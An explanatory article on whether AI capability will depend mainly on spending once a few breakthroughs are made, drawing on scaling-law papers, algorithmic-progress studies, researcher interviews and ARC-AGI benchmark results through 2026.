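# Whether AI capability becomes a matter of economics after a few breakthroughs

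## The claim that AI capability becomes a question of spending

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve because researchers find better methods and because companies run existing methods on more computers and more data. Most of the leading systems are large language models, which are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training begins with pre-training, in which a computer adjusts those numbers until the network predicts text well. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and training makes whatever led to a good score more likely.

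AI's recent history includes both breakthroughs and spending. In Burry, Clark and colleagues' *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that around 2017 most people expected general intelligence to come from agents that started from nothing and trained on harder and harder tasks. That approach produced superhuman players of particular games but nothing more general. Training on large bodies of existing data worked much better, and Clark credits two insights. The transformer, a network design from 2017, made such training far more efficient. Scaling laws, measured regularities linking a model's performance to its size and the compute and data used to train it, let companies estimate what a bigger model would do before paying for it, and the spending followed.

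Some people in AI think the rest of the story has the same shape. On their view only a few insights are missing, perhaps none, and once researchers have them, reaching superintelligence (AI well beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) depends mainly on how much anyone invests. That view bundles together three claims:

1. Few insights are missing. An insight, or breakthrough, is a new idea that lets an AI system do more with the same resources, or do something no amount of resources bought before.
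2. With those insights in hand, capability rises predictably with spending.
3. Money can buy further insights too, by putting more researchers (human or AI) and more computing power to work.

Any of these three claims can be true while the others are false. If only one idea is missing but nobody knows where to look for it, extra spending will achieve little until somebody has the idea. Capability could also rise with spending exactly as predicted, but the next improvement could cost more than the world can pay. And if money buys insight fast enough, the number of missing insights hardly matters, because needing a hundred of them would only raise the cost. Much therefore depends on whether spending can produce insights, which is also the hardest of the three to measure.

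### What the money buys

AI companies use computing power, or compute, to build models (training compute), to run them when people use them (inference compute), and to test research ideas, mostly on small models (experiment compute). All three uses require much the same chips, so a company that serves more customers has fewer left for experiments.

Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that a given level of capability takes less compute. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. The study found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and to generate synthetic text.

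Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. A company with 4 times the chips and algorithms 3 times as efficient has 12 times the effective compute. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner put the trend in algorithms at about half an order of magnitude a year, which is roughly a threefold gain each year and a 100,000-fold gain over a decade. The measure works well for a steady run of small efficiency gains, but poorly for an idea that makes possible something no number of chips could achieve before, because there is no old method to compare it with.

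AI capability has no natural unit, so researchers construct measures of it. A capabilities index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. Combining them helps because a single test can't distinguish models once they all score near the top. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene*, a 2025 talk at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, gave a doubling time of about seven months for the time horizon and extrapolated to a full day's work by early 2027.

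The choice of measure affects arguments about diminishing returns more than people tend to notice. The same series of models can improve linearly on a capability index and exponentially in the length of tasks they can complete, so the claim that progress is slowing may be true by one measure and false by the other.

### Who holds which claim

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, writes in *Three Observations* that it appears "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains" in AI capability (Altman, 2025). His first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. His second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. His third is that the social and economic value of intelligence grows faster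 than exponentially as intelligence increases linearly, so he sees no reason for investment to stop growing soon.

Taken alone, Altman's first observation, that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, implies steeply diminishing returns. If one step of intelligence requires a tenfold increase in resources, three steps require a thousandfold increase. The case for continued investment therefore depends on the third observation, about the value of each step. If each step multiplied value by ten, value would just keep pace with spending, and if value grows faster than any fixed multiple per step, it must eventually pull ahead. The arithmetic is correct, but the case for spending without limit needs evidence for both observations, and Altman cites scaling laws for the first but gives no measurement of value for the third. The falling price is a separate matter, since it comes partly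 from better methods, which are small insights.

Altman had given a shorter version in an earlier essay, *The Intelligence Age*. Lockwood's notes on it quote him as saying that deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) "got predictably better with scale". In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) says the least likely part of the work is done. He writes that the insights behind GPT-4 and o3, two OpenAI models, were hard-won but "will take us very far". He does not claim that no insights are missing. On whether insight can be bought, the essay says that if AI lets researchers do a decade's work in a year, or a month, the rate of progress will obviously change.

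Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes at it from the list of ingredients. In Patel's interview *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026) he restates a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 under the name "The Big Blob of Compute". Clever techniques don't matter very much, it holds, and about seven things do:

- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
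- the length of training
- an objective function (the score that training tries to improve) that keeps working at enormous scale
- two items to do with numerical stability, which keep a very large training run from breaking down

Amodei thinks reinforcement learning now scales as pre-training did, with scores on a wide variety of tasks rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Patel objects that nobody has published a scaling law for reinforcement learning like those for pre-training. In reply, Amodei cites Anthropic's own experience and the results other companies have released for mathematics contests.

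Money buys some of the seven items directly, but the rest are ideas. Somebody had to discover that predicting the next word is an objective that scales, and how to keep the numbers stable during training. The hypothesis is therefore better evidence that progress needs a few general insights than that it needs none. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, takes the list to cover only raw capability, which seems right. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic does not spend as though Amodei, its chief executive, were certain. Its revenue has grown about tenfold a year, and Amodei explains that a company growing that fast can fail if it overextends itself. Someone can believe that spending produces capability and still be unsure when that capability will earn money.

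Aschenbrenner gives the strongest version of the claim that money can buy insight. He imagines AI that can do the job of an AI researcher, which he describes as reading the literature, thinking of questions, running experiments and interpreting the results. The chips he expected companies to own by 2027 could then run perhaps 100 million human-equivalent researchers, soon at ten or more times human speed, compared with the few hundred people at a leading laboratory. He argues that this workforce could fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one. The mathematician I. J. Good had already written in 1965 of machines designing better machines in an "intelligence explosion", and Eliezer Yudkowsky later recast the idea as a question about returns on investment in thinking.

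His numbers are more modest than they look, because he assumes that about a millionfold increase in research effort makes progress only ten times faster. Each unit of effort would then yield a hundred-thousandth of what it did before. He allows for this drop mostly because of experiment compute, which he calls the most important bottleneck, since a million new researchers would share the same chips for testing their ideas. He expects them to get at least ten times more out of those chips by avoiding bugs, choosing experiments better and working at small scale. He also thinks many big breakthroughs were simple, such as adding a layer's input back to its output. If he's right about that, the missing insights may be numerous and easy to find, rather than few.

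Others have made similar claims to this last one since 2024. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Anthropic says its model Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. In November, Patel (2026) announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* and now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel's reason is that AI companies have needed little new theory so far and mostly care whether a new recipe trains better models, which a computer can check.

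### Where the critics part company with them

Critics object to the claim for different reasons. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, thinks progress is again limited by ideas that are still unknown. In Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he dates the age of scaling to roughly 2020–2025, points out that pre-training data is finite, and doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also thinks some breakthroughs are still missing. Other critics accept that effort produces ideas but expect the returns to diminish too fast for a chain reaction. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10–20% chance that within three years better AI, working with a fixed pool of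 compute, sets off a feedback loop worth many orders of magnitude. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. A third objection is that something other than money will run short. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, and Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes much of the AI boom to resources that already existed, namely a chip industry making close to 100 million graphics chips a year and a vast stock of digital text. Some of those reserves will run out, and a bigger budget can't immediately replenish them.

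### What would count as evidence

If few insights are missing, more training of a familiar kind should keep producing abilities that critics call out of reach. Amodei gives the example of GPT-1, an early OpenAI model that trained on a narrow body of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. Generalisation appeared once GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web. A weakness that persisted through repeated increases in training would suggest that more insights are needed. Learning efficiency is the obvious candidate, because models read trillions of words in pre-training, far more than any human does. Amodei agrees that this is a real puzzle but guesses that it won't matter. Sutskever thinks poor generalisation is the models' most fundamental fault.

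Insights are hard to count, however, because people can disagree about whether a given change required one. When companies moved their effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning, Amodei saw the same scaling as before, while Sutskever said he wouldn't even call it scaling. The claim can be tested only if someone names the missing ability in advance and says what sort of method would have to supply it.

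The spending claim is easier to check because it leads to forecasts. It gains support when researchers correctly predict a large model's performance from smaller models before training it. One measure of performance is loss on held-out text, which is the model's error in predicting passages it did not train on. The claim would lose support if loss kept falling as predicted while useful ability stalled. Sutskever suspects that something similar already happens in reinforcement learning, where companies build training tasks that resemble the benchmarks and get high scores that overstate what the models can do. Patel proposes tests that are harder to game, such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

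For the purchase of insight, Thompson's *The five most important debates in AI right now* (2026), written with the newsletter Understanding AI, lists four signs that AI is close to improving itself:

- it writes better code, faster, every few months
- it moves from narrow tasks to open-ended ones
- engineers hand over more work with no loss of quality
- researchers prefer its work to that of the best human coders, and outside evaluators agree that progress is speeding up

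Most of this evidence measures how much of the work AI does. Only the outside evaluators' judgement addresses whether research is producing ideas faster, and even a faster pace would not show whether chips or AI labour caused it, because companies add both at the same time. A clean test would hold experiment compute fixed, add AI researchers, and measure the effect on algorithmic progress.

Aschenbrenner reports an argument from his friend James Bradbury that academic machine-learning researchers, who number at least in the tens of thousands, contribute little to progress at the leading companies because they lack compute. Aschenbrenner answers that most of them worked on other problems and never saw the companies' unpublished methods. He adds that Google DeepMind reportedly had far more experiment compute than OpenAI without pulling ahead in algorithms. Both comparisons are rough, and the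 one about Google DeepMind rests on rumour. There would be much stronger evidence against the claim that capability becomes a question of spending if AI did nearly all the research at a leading company and its algorithms still improved about threefold a year, no faster than when a few hundred people did the work.

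## How many breakthroughs are still missing

In 2018 the Median Group, a research group, listed the major technical insights in the history of AI, going back to Han-dynasty China, and used the list to build an interactive model to estimate when the remaining insights will be found.

Epoch AI describes the method in a review of AI forecasts. The Median Group counted insights since 1945 that were at least as significant as the LSTM (long short-term memory, a pre-transformer design for processing sequences such as text). It fitted a straight line to their number over time, which gives a constant number of insights per year. The user then guesses what share of the necessary insights people have already found, and the model divides the number remaining by the yearly rate.

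If the N insights found so far are a share f of the total, and r new ones are found each year, the wait for the rest is N(1 − f)/(f × r) years. Suppose for simplicity that the N insights accumulated at that constant rate since 1945, so that N/r is about 80 years. The wait is then about 9 years for someone who guesses that 90% of the insights have been found, 80 years for a guess of 50%, and 720 years for a guess of 10%. The historical record gives no basis for choosing between 90% and 10%, because it covers only the insights people have already had.

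The model also lets users replace the single guess with a Pareto distribution, which leaves a substantial chance that the total is many times the number found so far. In Epoch AI's summary, the model gives an 8% chance of transformative or general AI by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median date beyond 3000. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five forecasting models, they gave this one 3%. They pointed out that the rate of discovery may not stay constant. It could fall if the early insights were the easy ones, or rise as investment grows. If the rate has been constant while the field grew enormously, each insight now takes far more effort than it used to.

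### Where past gains came from

Counting insights gives each one equal weight. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how much compute individual insights saved. A method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute counts as a tenfold saving. An earlier study had estimated a total saving of 22,000-fold in language-model pre-training between 2012 and 2023, a figure that other researchers dispute.

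They began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a network at a time. In a small transformer, they changed components such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the network's numbers) and the method for tracking word order, then measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the move from LSTM to transformer, reduced it 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate results would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for untested improvements, such as better data, still left the total under 100-fold.

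That left a factor of hundreds to explain, so they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The gap between the two designs widened as compute grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A modern transformer also had an advantage over one without the main improvements made since 2017, but that advantage stayed about the same at every size.

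A second change also mattered more at scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had published a scaling law that led companies to put too much of any extra compute into larger models and too little into more data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it with a rule known as Chinchilla scaling, under which model size and data grow in equal proportion. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues' estimates look like this:

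| Change | Compute saving | Share of the total, counted in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The three multiply to about 3,360-fold, or just under twelve doublings, and the first two supply more than ten of those.

This supports the idea that a few key breakthroughs account for most of the progress, but not the idea that progress afterwards depends only on spending. The transformer improved efficiency several hundredfold at the budgets companies had for training in 2023, but less than tenfold at the budget of a small experiment. A company that stopped increasing its compute would therefore have missed much of the gain from an idea it already had. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of what people measure as steady algorithmic progress may be compute growth of this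 kind. In one example, they take a series of mixture-of-experts transformers (which use only part of the network for each word) trained on ever more compute. The series gains about 63% in efficiency every year when measured against an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage when measured against an ordinary transformer.

The general pattern is more reliable than the exact shares. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the result depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers have also spent years learning how to tune transformers and far less time on scaling LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

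Data is the other weak point, because Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it. Patel and Jerry Han did, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), and credited better data with a 12-fold saving between 2019 and 2025, against 3.7-fold for better model recipes. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so the largest item in the table falls outside their period. Their experiments were also small, and they think improved designs mattered mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down. Still, their result makes progress since 2019 look less like a handful of breakthroughs and more like steady work on filtering text. Ryan Greenblatt, whom they cite, notes that automated researchers could find many such improvements just by testing them. That would support the claim that money buys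 insight more than the claim that few insights remain.

### Why the count is so uncertain

Compute savings are a poor measure of some insights. Gundlach and colleagues found that certain changes to normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a workable range, saved little compute but made training much more reliable. Other advances shorten a training run without reducing the number of operations. Counting only large compute savings leaves out these advances, even though a very large run might fail without them.

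People also tend to recognize insights late, and confirming that an idea is right may take far more compute than coming up with it. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever recalls that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 graphics chips from 2017, which he equates to about two of today's. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, needed only two chips of its own time. He concludes that a new idea doesn't need the largest computers. Patel replies that the transformer became the standard design only as people confirmed that it worked with more and more compute, and Sutskever agrees.

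Gundlach and colleagues found that a change that brings a several-hundredfold improvement at large scale can look like a less than tenfold improvement at small scale. They also raise the possibility that some methods do worse than their alternatives in small tests but would do better in large ones. A laboratory that screens ideas with small tests would discard those methods. Some of the missing insights may therefore already exist in papers whose ideas nobody has tried at scale, and these could reasonably be counted as either missing or found.

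Some advances are hard to separate cleanly from the scaling that came before them. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge credits algorithmic breakthroughs with making reinforcement learning work on language models, but says that pre-trained models were by then good enough to earn some reward on their first attempts. Earlier models would have failed nearly every time, so they would have had nothing to learn from.

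### What researchers think is missing

In January 2026 Hassabis told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs" before artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with every human cognitive ability. His first candidate was continual learning. Today's models can look things up and keep notes, but the network doesn't change after training ends, and he said nobody had worked out how to update it through use. He also listed better memory, more efficient use of the context window (the text a model can take into account at once), and better long-term reasoning and planning.

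That is already more than two items, though a single idea might supply several of them. At a World Economic Forum session the same month, he again spoke of one or two missing ingredients, this time for scientific creativity, the ability to come up with a question or theory and not just solve a problem someone else has posed. "One or two" seems to mean "not many". He also allowed that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but said that, if pushed, he would bet against it.

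In the Kantrowitz interview, Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away. The eleven years that Gundlach and colleagues studied included two large changes. At that rate, one or two more would take about five to eleven years, which is close to his forecast, but two events are far too few for the match to mean much. By October, he expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). A forecast can shorten because someone has made one of the missing breakthroughs or because existing methods have gone further than expected, and the new date alone doesn't show which.

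Hassabis has also proposed a test, similar to Patel's, for the creativity he thinks is missing: train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The ability being tested is specified in advance and the training data can't contain the answer, so a pass would be very strong evidence that current methods can produce new theories. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the surviving text from before 1911 is a small fraction of what today's models train on, and the system might fail for lack of data. Hassabis had told Kantrowitz that solving Erdős problems (open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős) was far from true invention. AI has since settled much harder mathematical problems, but people had already posed those too.

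Sutskever argues that AI still lacks a basic principle of learning, since models generalize much worse than people do. He accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, which our ancestors practiced for hundreds of millions of years, but not in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone. Because people still learn those well from little data, he infers that they have a better general method of learning and that a machine could have it too. This is a good argument that something remains to be found, although he concedes that neurons may do more computing than people think, in which case part of the gap would be due to computing resources. He says he has ideas about the missing principle but that circumstances make it hard to discuss them. If other companies are also withholding ideas, any public count of insights is too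 low.

He also argues that scaling drew everyone in the industry into the same work, so there are now more companies than ideas. He later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

Hassabis describes the AI researcher Yann LeCun as thinking that large language models are a dead end. Hassabis disagrees. He is sure that large models will be a key component of AGI and wonders only whether they'll be the sole one. If he is right, money spent on today's models pays for part of the final system, whatever else is missing. If LeCun is right, the foundation is still missing too, and most of that money is going to the wrong place.

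People at the other end of the debate think existing methods will suffice. Amodei, who spoke alongside Hassabis at the World Economic Forum session, expects models that are good at coding and AI research to help build their successors. He finds it very hard to see how this could take longer than a few years, although he accepts that AI can't speed up some steps, such as chip manufacturing. This view allows that some insights may still be missing, as long as existing methods are good enough to find them.

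### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI tests offer a way to check such claims, because their designers look for tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. Version 2 consists of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Each puzzle was solved by at least two untrained people, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual contest built around the tests. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%. Mowshowitz quotes that figure from ARC Prize, which runs the tests, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

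The ARC Prize Foundation launched version 3 in March 2026 with *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of small computer games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the scoring punishes wasted moves: an AI that takes ten times as many actions as a skilled first-time human player gets 1% for that level, not 10%. A low score can therefore hide some partial success. People could solve every game, and no leading model scored above 1%. OpenAI's successive models then did as follows:

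| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 0.26% | – |
| GPT-5.5 (spring) | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports the spring score, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the July scores.

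Part of the rise needed no new model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, including none, and each full run of the test cost $17,000 to $23,000, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the standard setup. Preserving earlier work improved the score more than reasoning for longer did. Memory was on Hassabis's list, but this modest engineering change leaves the network itself unchanged, so it isn't the continual learning he had in mind.

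The setup can't explain the whole gain, because GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help in July and reached only 38.3%. The rest came from the newer model, Astra, but the public evidence doesn't show what made it better. ARC Prize describes how Astra plays, including the compact algebraic notation it uses to keep track of the games, but not how OpenAI trained it. More compute, practice on similar games or an unpublished idea could each explain the improvement.

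Even so, the case is evidence against the view that these games needed a breakthrough that was years away. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, but Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. That comparison covers only experience within a game and excludes the enormous amount of training beforehand, so it doesn't address Sutskever's complaint about how much data models need. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI.

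The public contest gives a better view of what new methods can do, because entries run under strict compute limits (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on version 2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, and credits symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test. On version 3, an early milestone prize went to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. Entrants couldn't get these results by using more chips during the test, but they could start from better open models, which other people had spent another year's compute on training. The winning code is public, so researchers could run the 2026 methods on the open models of 2025 to see how much of the gain remains.

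## What spending buys once a method is known

The claim that capability rises predictably with spending rests mainly on scaling laws. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, made the best-known early measurements. They trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and measured each one's loss per token, or piece of text. When the model had enough data and a suitable size, the loss followed a power law:

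L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the text is divided into tokens. The exponent, 0.05, determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. Doubling compute reduces the loss by 3.4%, because 2^−0.05 is 0.966. Ten times the compute reduces it by 11%. Dividing the loss by k takes k^20 times the compute, because 1/0.05 is 20.

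| Reduction in loss | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 times as much |
| 10% | 8.2 times |
| 20% | 87 times |
| 50% | about a million times |

Suppose a training run costs $10 million. At the same price for compute, a run that achieves 10% lower loss costs $82 million, and one that lowers loss by another 10% costs about $680 million. The returns diminish steeply but very regularly. Kaplan and colleagues found that the relationship held across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

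Their formula would let loss fall all the way to zero, which can't happen because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with a floor:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable text itself is. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model must be trained on less data. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the size term is 0.05 and the data term is 0.25, so most of the loss that DeepMind could still remove came from too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla,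 which is a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text. The formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, compared with 1.99 for Gopher.

Kaplan and colleagues had favoured larger models partly because they used the same training length and the same schedule for adjusting the network in every run. Hoffmann and colleagues found that this made training on less data look worse than it was. So even a very regular scaling law can be misleading. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight curve in their own results, so projections based on very small models differed from those based on larger ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a scaling law as a local description of the data rather than a theorem.

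With the 2022 constants and the best split of compute between model size and training data, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. Halving that excess loss takes about 90 times the compute, and halving it again takes another factor of 90.

### Why lower loss is not the same as greater ability

Loss is an average over every token, including many that any decent model predicts easily, so a small change in loss can go with a large change in what the model can do. Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, although its loss by the formula was only about 3% lower.

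Long tasks can magnify small improvements further. If a task has 100 steps and a model has a 2% chance of making a fatal mistake at each one, it finishes the task 13% of the time. At an error rate of 1% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 0.5% it finishes 61%. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a smooth improvement per step can look like a sudden new ability.

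A model can lower its loss without becoming more useful, for example by getting better at predicting boilerplate or the habits of particular websites. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on books and encyclopedia articles fell along with loss on the training text, so the improvement is at least broad. But loss measures how well a model predicts text that people have already written, so a scaling law for loss doesn't cover the ability that matters most for superintelligence, which is solving problems that nobody has solved.

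### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Scaling curves for reinforcement learning measure success at tasks, which is closer to ability. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) presented a scaling law for reinforcement learning a few months before Patel told Amodei that nobody had published one. The models it covered were much smaller than the leading ones, and the curve had a less encouraging shape.

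They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tracked its pass rate, the share of attempts it got right, on 1,000 problems held out of training. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

gain so far = (ceiling − starting pass rate) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the amount that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. When fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, the curve closely predicted the next 50,000. This supports Amodei's view that reinforcement learning scales predictably. But the curve also levels off, so for a given recipe, each additional chip-hour eventually adds almost nothing.

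Some changes to the recipe raised the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, and some training objectives also raised it. Many other popular techniques only changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. Some recipes that did better in short runs had lower ceilings, but a fitted curve could reveal this early. This partly answers the worry, prompted by Gundlach and colleagues' results, that small tests would discard methods that work best at scale.

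These ceilings are less worrying than they sound. Any curve of pass rates has to flatten because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, and the model was practising on the same set of problems repeatedly. A company can switch to harder problems once the old ones stop helping, but someone has to find or build them, and the curve doesn't show how much that would cost.

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, compares buying more reinforcement learning for a reasoning model with buying more inference compute, which lets the model reason for longer on each question. Ord began with two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20%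 to 80% would take roughly 10,000 times as much. Later comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5 fitted the same ratio, in which ten times the reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as three times the inference compute.

Companies could afford to scale up reinforcement learning at first because it was such a small part of training. If it rises from 1% to 10% of the pre-training budget, the total bill grows by less than a tenth. Once the two budgets are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord estimated that matching one past jump between GPT generations would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. He concluded in November 2025 that perhaps one or two more cheap jumps remained, after which companies would have to rely on inference, which they pay for with every use.

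Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the burden lasts. The cost of reaching a given capability level falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 at first might cost $500 two years later. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, which cut the cost about threefold despite a higher price per token. Epoch AI also notes that Ord read his ratio from a few points on charts with the compute figures removed, and that the recipe in Khatri and colleagues' study had more than twice the slope of a common older one.

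The argument about costs is the stronger part of the reply, but it applies only to capabilities that already exist. The first model to do something new still costs the full price. On the ratio, models have improved greatly since Ord wrote, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning compute and how much from better training recipes or larger base models.

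A company can also use inference compute to run many copies of a model as a team. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, most of the benefit came from going from one agent to ten. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. So the larger teams were mostly faster. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company didn't know whether its 10,000-agent run on the Navier–Stokes problem needed more than 1,000 agents. He gave the teamwork less than a tenth of the credit. But in a test by Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, a team finished one task that a single agent never completed.

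### How much of the progress depends on growing budgets

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the time horizon as a function of effective compute. They estimate an elasticity of 0.454, meaning that a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%, and a tenfold rise lengthens it 2.8-fold.

The estimate uses two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same methods. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, the points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, with some flattening at the top. Part of the flattening seems to come from training the larger models on too little data for their size, because correcting for this improved the fit.

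We can then use the elasticity to divide past progress between compute and software. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, which requires effective compute to grow about 13.7-fold. Whitfill and colleagues attribute about 3.5-fold of this to algorithms and about 3.9-fold to physical compute, or roughly half each on a logarithmic scale. The software share is what remains after subtracting compute, so it also includes better data and any error in the elasticity. The 95% interval for the software share is about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. If some algorithms save more compute at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the two shares aren't really separate.

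Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress also comes from compute, because researchers need it for experiments. Slower growth in compute would therefore slow algorithmic progress too. If the growth rate of compute halved, the horizon would double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

OpenAI projects that growth in its computing budget will slow from about 2028. If it does, this analysis implies that a model that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. If the flattening at the top of the data is real and continues, the delays would be longer. A model that completes week-long tasks half the time would then arrive seven years late instead of two.

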